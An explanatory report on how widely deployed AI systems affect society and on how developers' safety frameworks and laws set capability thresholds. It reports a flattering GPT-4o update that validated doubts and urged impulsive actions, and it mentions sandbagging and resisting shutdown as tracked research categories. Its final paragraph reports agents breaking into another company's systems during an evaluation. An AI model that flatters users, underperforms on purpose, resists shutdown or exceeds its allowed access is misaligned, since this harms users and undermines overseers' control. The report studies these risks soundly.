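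The two studies disagree about whether newer models caused the growing gains. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks produced sharply more after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. They credit the better model more than the developers' growing experience. In the study by He and colleagues, output also rose around model releases, but it rose just as much around a fake release date chosen as a check. Everyone was using AI more by then, so the timing alone couldn't show whether the new models caused the rise. The same objection applies to the Claude Code finding, because those developers also had more practice by the time Opus 4.5 came out.

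When the next model comes out, a company could settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams access a month or two before the rest. All the teams would have similar experience with AI, so the difference in their output would come from the model. The company should measure finished features and review time as well as pull requests.

### Results that arrive after the next model

The novice trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in between. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they roughly triple in those nearly six months. That pace comes from software tasks and may not apply to laboratory help. But the eight weeks of laboratory work alone lasted longer than the seven weeks a model typically leads the ECI.

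A delay weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If a trial finds that an old model gives novices substantial help, a more capable successor with the same access and safeguards probably will too. But a successor may help even if the trial found no clear benefit from the old model. Hong and colleagues' upper estimate of 2.62 times the success rate applies to the models of summer 2025, and the effect of 2026 models could be larger.

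Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping the tasks, scoring rules and ethical approval ready, then recruiting new participants as soon as a major model appears. They could also give each new model the written parts of the tasks immediately and save the full trial for models that do much better on them. That would be a reasonable way to choose what to test, but the mid-2025 models had already done well on written biology tests, and novices using them still rarely finished the tasks.

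## Why wide deployment can give moderately capable systems large effects

Trials and company records show what a model changes for one person or one firm. A society feels the sum of all those changes, and a model well behind the frontier can account for much of that sum if enough people use it. The argument has three premises:

1. A system's total effect is the number of uses multiplied by the average effect of each use.
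2. Low prices and easy access can multiply the number of uses far more than a new generation of models multiplies the effect of each use.
3. When millions of people use the same model, its effects tend to push in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose a frontier model changes the decisions of 10% of its 10,000 users, while a weaker, free model changes the decisions of 0.1% of its 100 million users. The weaker model changes the decisions of 100,000 people, compared with 1,000 for the frontier model.

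Prices have fallen fast enough to make the second premise plausible. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a roughly 280-fold drop at about the same level of capability.

The third premise matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a model nudges each of $N$ people one unit up or down, with both directions equally likely. If any two nudges have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical size of the net effect is

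$$\sqrt{N+N(N-1)\rho}$$

If a system nudges a million people by about one unit each, in random and independent directions, the nudges mostly cancel out and their sum is typically about 1,000 units. If the nudges have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, the sum is typically about 100,000 units.

### From prevalence to harm

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures that show how small percentages become large numbers of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of its weekly users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder applied the percentages to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users:

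| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The estimates also include false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a condition is rare. Suppose 400 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 360. If it also wrongly flags 0.034% of everyone else, that adds 340 people, for a total of 700, or 0.07% of users. Nearly half of the people flagged would be false alarms, even though the detector was right about more than 99.9% of unaffected users.

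Even a perfect count would show only how common these crises are among users, and some of any 800 million people will be in crisis in a given week. The harm ChatGPT causes depends on how much it changes what happens to them:

$$\text{extra harm}=N\times q\times(r_1-r_0)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $q$ is the share in crisis, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the chances of a bad outcome with and without the chatbot. Suppose the bad outcome is failing to seek help. If ChatGPT raises that risk by 0.1 percentage points among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, 1,200 fewer people will seek help, and if it lowers the risk by the same amount, 1,200 more will. OpenAI's figures give an estimate of $N\times q$ but don't measure $r_1-r_0$, so they don't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk.

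Lawsuits don't yet fill this gap. OpenAI says a court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. These cases are still allegations, and even a proven one would not show the average effect on all users.

Small changes in a model's behaviour matter at this scale. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By its own automated grading, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9% that still failed is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The update would barely change the model's ECI score or its METR time horizon, yet it affected how ChatGPT answers more than a million vulnerable people a week. Giving such an update to a random group of users first would show whether it leads more of them to contact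 a helpline.

### Volume at low cost

Writing a personal message to each target takes time, which limits how many people a fraudster can reach. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI removes this limit. They sent 101 participants emails containing a link. The link was clicked by 12% of those who got a generic phishing email, 54% of those who got a personalised email from human experts, and 54% of those who got one from an automated system that researched each target online and wrote the message itself.

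An AI system that is no better than an expert can still make an unprofitable crime profitable by lowering its cost. Suppose one personalised message in 1,000 brings a criminal $2,000, so the average message earns $2. If writing each message takes $5 worth of someone's time, the scheme loses money. If a model writes it for five cents, the scheme makes $1.95 per message, and the criminal can keep sending messages until the targets run out.

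This is good evidence about the cost of deception but weak evidence about actual losses. Each group had only about 25 people, and clicking a link isn't the same as losing money. Crime figures don't help much, because victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the message.

The evidence on political persuasion is much stronger, and it directly addresses how much a model's size matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Each tenfold increase in a model's effective compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.50 points because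 OpenAI had changed the post-training. At the earlier rate, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain from size alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each conversational turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This suggests that limiting access to the largest models would not stop others from building persuasive ones. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, so the result doesn't quite prove that anyone with a laptop could do the same.

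A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that leading models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage came from the amount of text. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

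The models' advantage extended to real money, at least in small amounts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the debaters and other human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

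An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if it reached millions of people, but someone would first have to get their attention. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants received about £12 an hour, so their time cost about £2.80 per conversation, while the model's replies cost pennies. A campaign without an audience would therefore save little by using AI, because most of its spending would go on getting people's attention. The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

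### One error, repeated everywhere

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. It carries risks even if the algorithm is good. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. When employers judge independently, a good applicant overlooked by one may be hired by another, but employers who all use the same rule will all overlook the same person.

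*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and tests what causes it. Systems that shared training data reliably made more uniform decisions about the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee identical errors.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them. Errors may therefore become more correlated as frontier models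 improve.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would get no interviews. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which is closer to 0.3% than to 75% but still more than 60 times the rate under random ranking. Not all of that 20% is due to error, because some applicants are unsuited to the job and any sensible set of firms would reject them. Applicants as a whole might even benefit, since firms fill a similar number of jobs either way and those who get offers have more to choose from, but the applicants whom every model underrates are worse off.

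The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of a shared error. Over 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a version of the model that its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering or agreeable". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

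Several changes had looked good separately, including one that rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that, combined, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The model then passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and a small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it and later called that decision wrong.

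The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it counted what people liked, and people often like being flattered. One flattering answer does little damage, but the same bias in every conversation on a service used by hundreds of millions of people could influence many decisions. The incident shows how far an error can spread, though its harm is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice that weekend. Central control also allowed OpenAI to fix the error within a week, which would have been impossible for a comparable bias in millions of human advisers.

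### Displacement without large productivity gains

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain how mediocre technology can be worse for workers than excellent technology. Automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers demand for their labour, but it also cuts costs, which makes the economy richer and raises demand for labour elsewhere. The economists are most worried about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but barely cheaper than them, and so do little to raise demand for labour elsewhere.

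Suppose a company pays $20 for an hour of customer service. An AI system that does the same work for $19 replaces the worker but saves only 5%, so it creates little new spending that could lead to other jobs. A better model that does the work for $2 displaces no more people from that task, but it saves 90% and so does much more to create work elsewhere.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for signs of displacement in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Overall employment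 in the sample grew by 6%, so there was no sign of mass displacement.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap had already reached 15% in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out. If AI is responsible, models that are now far behind the frontier caused most of the gap.

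It is hard to say whether AI is responsible, because the same occupations moved to remote work. Remote work makes new staff harder to supervise and train, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires between occupations with low and high exposure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

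The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

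Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some good answers to alternative explanations for the gap. It persists when they control for remote work. The exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap has kept growing since. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They present the results as early descriptive evidence and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

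The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different outcomes over different periods. Lambert and Schindler measured who got hired up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people had jobs up to mid-2026. Both have to separate the effects of exposure to AI from those of exposure to remote work, which is difficult because the two have a rank correlation of 0.77 and few occupations are highly exposed to only one. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI may well have added to it since. Researchers could test this by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

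### Slow dependence of institutions

An institution can come to depend on AI without deciding to, through steps that each make sense at the time. For example, a manager lets a model write first drafts, then stops hiring people to write them, and some years later has nobody who learned the work well enough to check the model.

When a profession hires fewer beginners, it shrinks slowly enough to escape notice. Suppose a profession has 40-year careers and an equal number of people of every age. If it starts hiring 20% fewer beginners, its size falls by only 0.5% in the first year and 5% after ten years. By then, though, it has 20% fewer people with under ten years' experience, and no quick way to replace them.

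Skills can also fade in people who keep their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or workload may have changed too, so the drop doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. The tool was a narrow image-recognition system, with far less general capability than a leading language model.

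If the doctors did lose skill, comparing examinations with and without AI would overstate the tool's benefit, because the doctors' unaided performance would be worse than before they adopted it. Similarly, a 2028 trial of a new language model could find a large uplift partly because people had forgotten how to work without AI. To detect this, researchers would need to test people's unaided performance every few years, starting before they adopt the tool.

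Dependence also makes mistakes harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model because it had a good older version to restore. A hospital or tax office that no longer has enough trained staff to work without an AI system can't stop using it so easily, even if it discovers a serious fault.

### Is adoption too slow?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

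Estimates of AI adoption depend on what researchers count. Close to 50% of American workers use AI, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But in the US Census Bureau's business survey, only 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 9% did by mid-2025. That survey gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000, and it can miss employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone. The share was considerably higher when the Bureau later asked about AI use in any business function.

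The share of time spent using AI is lower still. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is a better objection to the argument from deployment scale than the low number of firms using AI, because the argument depends on the number of uses.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect displacement and dependence to take years, since both require organisations to change how they work. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of fraud, flattery and emotional attachment, because criminals and people who ask chatbots for advice outside work don't need a company's approval. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before most firms had reorganised their work.

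### Do bottlenecks limit the total?

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies three numbers to estimate how much AI could raise productivity over ten years. AI could affect about 19.9% of the economy's tasks. Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. The average cost saving on each would be 14.4%:

$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.66\%$$

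After allowing for harder tasks, on which AI would save less, he lowers the estimate to about 0.53% over the whole decade.

Other economists have used the same arithmetic and got much larger totals, mostly because they used different inputs. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) gives a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over ten years. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. For example, if AI could affect 40% of tasks instead of 19.9%, and firms automated half of them, Acemoglu's saving of 14.4% would give a total of 2.9%.

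AI could have a large effect on people's lives even if Acemoglu's low estimate is right. If tasks are spread evenly across workers, 4.6% of tasks is the work of about 7 million Americans. Automating it could put many of them out of work while adding less than 1% to productivity, which is what Acemoglu and Restrepo fear from so-so technology. Productivity figures also leave out most of the effects of flattery, political persuasion and bad advice in a crisis. The bottlenecks that hold back productivity are therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of an economic boom, but a weak reason to doubt that moderately capable systems can have large effects when widely deployed.

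### Defences can scale too

The same low prices help defenders. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms, and an email provider can apply such a filter to every account at once.

The result depends on whether attacks grow faster than defences improve. Suppose criminals send a million fraudulent messages and a filter lets through 10%, so 100,000 arrive. If AI helps them send 20 million and a better filter lets through only 1%, 200,000 arrive, twice as many as before even though the filter is ten times better. The filter would have to let through no more than 0.5% to keep the number from rising.

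Persuasion is harder to filter, because it can consist entirely of legal opinions and true statements. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Their own results suggest that a platform could instead limit how much text an automated account sends in political conversations, since the models lost their advantage when they had to write at human length and speed. That wouldn't protect people who choose to ask a chatbot for its views, and limiting all chatbots would make them much less useful for other tasks.

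### Harms that need capability more than users

The first premise holds only if small effects add up, and some don't. A million people who each get slightly better advice on laboratory work don't jointly produce a biological weapon. A single group has to complete every difficult step, so a model that can't help with the hardest step may add very little risk, however many people use it.

Repeated attempts can make up for low skill when success is easy to check. For example, a model that finds a usable software flaw on one attempt in 10,000 will find one about 100 times in a million attempts. But repetition doesn't help with a task that is beyond the model's ability.

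A system can also have a large effect with very few users. Claude Mythos Preview was helping partner organisations find serious software flaws before the public could use it, so the number of users would not have shown its importance.

So policymakers need different information for different harms. For fraud, flattery and displacement, they should track how many people use a system, what it costs and how many services rely on the same model. They should do this for models several generations old as well as new ones. For biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, they should test the most capable models before anyone outside the developer has access.

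## Which capabilities developers and lawmakers put first

Most official lists of dangerous capabilities cover harms that require a very capable model, while separate laws deal with the effects of wide use. AI developers wrote the first lists in safety policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published such policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

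### Seven lists compared

Three of the lists below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The EU's list is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to show they comply with the AI Act. China's is in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from September 2025.

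| List | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research done by AI | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under study | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Anthropic | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes | No threshold |
| EU Code | Yes | Yes | As a route to loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| California | Yes | If the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | No | Yes | No |
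| New York, as amended | Yes | As in California | No | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only full category on all seven lists. California defines a cyberattack narrowly, leaving out attacks in which a criminal directs a model step by step. China's framework is the broadest and also covers job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots, but it has no capability thresholds.

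A developer may also act on a capability that isn't on its list. Anthropic's history of changes to its policy (2026) mentions thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyberattack. Yet Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partner organisations, so that they could use it to fix software flaws.

Lists that share a category can set very different thresholds for it. For AI research, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold is AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. OpenAI's "critical" level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a roughly fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, with a new generation of model taking a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's lower threshold requires only that AI has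 accelerated progress "substantially". METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is much closer to a twofold threshold than a fivefold one, though the companies use different baselines.

### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. California's law sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

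To comply with these laws, OpenAI published a second list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, so OpenAI now has two official definitions of severe harm, one for its own decisions and one for regulators.

The words "single incident" exclude most of the harms that come from wide use. Suppose a million people each lose $2,000 to fraudulent messages written by AI. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but it would count only if someone could show that all the messages belonged to one incident. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by defining systemic risk partly by a model's reach and including harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale.

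In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. So far, these cover weapons and a model's ability to evade human control.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing what to track. A capability has to create a risk that passes five tests:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
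2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.
4. **New:** the same people couldn't have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. **Immediate or hard to undo:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

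The ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon meets all five criteria. The path to harm is clear, and researchers can test whether a model helps with each stage of the work. An attack could kill thousands of people, and those deaths would be irreversible. A novice would have struggled to carry out such an attack in 2021.

Unlike the others, the second test depends on how well a risk can be tested as well as how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons pose a severe risk, but OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, partly because the company can't fully study it without classified information. OpenAI moved it to a list of "research categories", which also includes sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The rule makes sense because a threshold can't trigger safeguards if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, but it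 could leave a serious risk without safeguards because that risk is hard to test.

The fixed date in the fourth test lets small gains add up. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools available just before its release, every gain might look small, and a long series of small gains would never count as new. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

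When choosing safeguards, both companies consider marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including newer ones. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, one more such model may add little harm. This reasoning is sound for each company individually, but it could lead every company to lower its safeguards in response to the others. OpenAI says it would lower its safeguards only if it announced the change, judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stayed more protective than the rival.

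### Should persuasion be on the list?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. It said the risk didn't fit its five criteria but didn't specify which ones the risk failed to meet. Persuasion is measurable, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed. Influence campaigns are much older than AI, but running one far more cheaply could count as new under OpenAI's wording. The models' effect on opinions mostly faded within months, so the harm may not be hard to undo, although an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

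OpenAI's best argument is about severity, since it is hard to see how shifts in opinion would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where a picture or text came from. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that the new version of the framework downgraded or excluded key risk areas.

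OpenAI took persuasion off its list. Google DeepMind accepted much of the same reasoning but kept manipulation on its own list. Its threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google DeepMind concludes that costly protection against theft of the model isn't justified, because such harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. It therefore recommends lighter security for manipulation than for automated AI research.

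The EU Code includes manipulation because the AI Act's idea of systemic risk includes risks to society and fundamental rights. OpenAI therefore put the category back in its list for regulators, which mentions influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk levels for manipulation, although it does for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

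Monitoring users is a reasonable way to address influence operations, because testing a model can't reveal who will use it or whom they will target. But monitoring wouldn't catch a developer that made its own chatbot favour a political position, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers. A persuasion test before each release would at least show whether a new version is much better at changing people's minds than the last.

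OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update less than two weeks after removing persuasion from the list. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have prevented the update, because a model can flatter people without being good at changing their minds.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers mostly use training compute to decide which models their rules cover, because they need a criterion they can apply before anyone has tested a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California and New York set the threshold at $10^{26}$. GPT-4's training took an estimated $2\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the states' threshold. California requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if its annual revenue is also more than $500 million.

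A developer can predict training compute before training starts, but compute is an imperfect guide to capability, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed. California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but none of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

Compute is an especially poor guide to persuasion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

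$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx7\times10^{23}$$

That is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Yet with help from a second model, it was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The EU Code lists manipulation, but its safety rules apply only to models classed as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can put a smaller model in that class, and the number of users is among its criteria, so the EU has a way to cover a moderately capable model with very wide reach.

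OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already cover. It doesn't use a compute threshold.

### When a new version needs a new assessment

Developers release models too often to repeat every expensive test, so they need a rule for when a smaller check is enough. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every model its framework covers. These include all new frontier models, models with a major change, such as the release of their weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and models with a minor update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. If the results are unclear, OpenAI's safety advisers can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

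Google DeepMind fully assesses each new frontier model before its first public release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. To find out, it looks at general benchmarks and may run quick versions of its safety tests.

Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, which prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a company runs a full assessment only when a model's score on a safety test rises by more than three points, and each of five updates adds three points. If it compares each update with the one before, it never runs a full assessment, even though the score rises 15 points in total. Comparing with the last fully assessed version would trigger an assessment at the second update, which scores six points higher.

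Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Six months is a long gap at the current pace of progress. The first policy also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic found that it couldn't predict confidently enough what a model at that scale could do, so it relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

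### A successor model under the EU rules

Suppose a company trains a model, A, with $4\times10^{25}$ operations. It completes the full assessment under the EU Code, finds the risks acceptable and sends its report to the EU's AI Office. Two months later, it gives A more reinforcement learning to make a version called A2, and it trains a smaller, cheaper model, A-mini, on A's answers. It runs quick safety tests on all three:

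| Test | A | A2 | A-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Biology | 62% | 62% | 55% |
| Manipulation | 30% | 30% | 27% |

A2 has a new name, but the Commission's guidelines treat further training after the same large pretraining run as part of the same model. The company therefore has to decide whether A's report still holds. OpenAI says it would update a report if, for example, further post-training materially changed a model's capabilities.

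The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. The newer model must meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different ways for the harm to happen.
- Its scores on the quick tests are no higher, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no other known difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could raise the risk.

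A2 fails the second condition because it scored 17 points higher on cyberattack. The company has to assess the cyberattack risk fully before it releases A2, and bring in independent evaluators if it can find qualified ones. A-mini meets the second condition, and the company can probably rely on A's assessment if it offers A-mini the same way it offers A. It can't rely on that assessment if it lets anyone download A-mini, because users could remove the safeguards.

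For its most capable models, the company must also consider every six months whether the report needs an update. OpenAI's framework lists three reasons not to update: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe or safer.

The quick test is the weak point, because if A has already saturated it, even a much more dangerous successor could meet the second condition. GPT-6 Astra, for example, saturated the original ExploitBench. A regulator should accept a comparison only on a test that the older model hasn't saturated.

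### Laws about how people use AI

Other laws apply to a particular use of AI, whatever the model's capability or training compute:

- **Employment:** The EU's AI Act classes systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss as high-risk, and requires measures such as human oversight and record-keeping.
- **Companion chatbots:** California's SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI.
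- **Intimate images:** The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

These laws address the harms of wide deployment much better than capability thresholds do. A hiring tool built on a small, old model can treat thousands of applicants unfairly without approaching any capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. The employment rules still apply to it, and nobody has to show that the model is more capable than its predecessor.

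The weakness of laws that regulate specific uses of AI is that lawmakers have to know about a harmful use before they can write a rule for it. That works for hiring and intimate images, where people can complain and lawmakers can change the law after the first cases. It would work badly for biological weapons, because the first case could kill thousands of people.

The EU uses both approaches for manipulation. The AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI that cause significant harm, whatever the model, and the Code also asks developers of the largest models to assess the risk of manipulation in advance.

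### Priorities shift to training and internal use

Most of the early frameworks focused on release, when outsiders could first misuse a model. In 2026, developers and lawmakers paid more attention to what a model could do while its developer was still training or testing it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in some training and promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework*.

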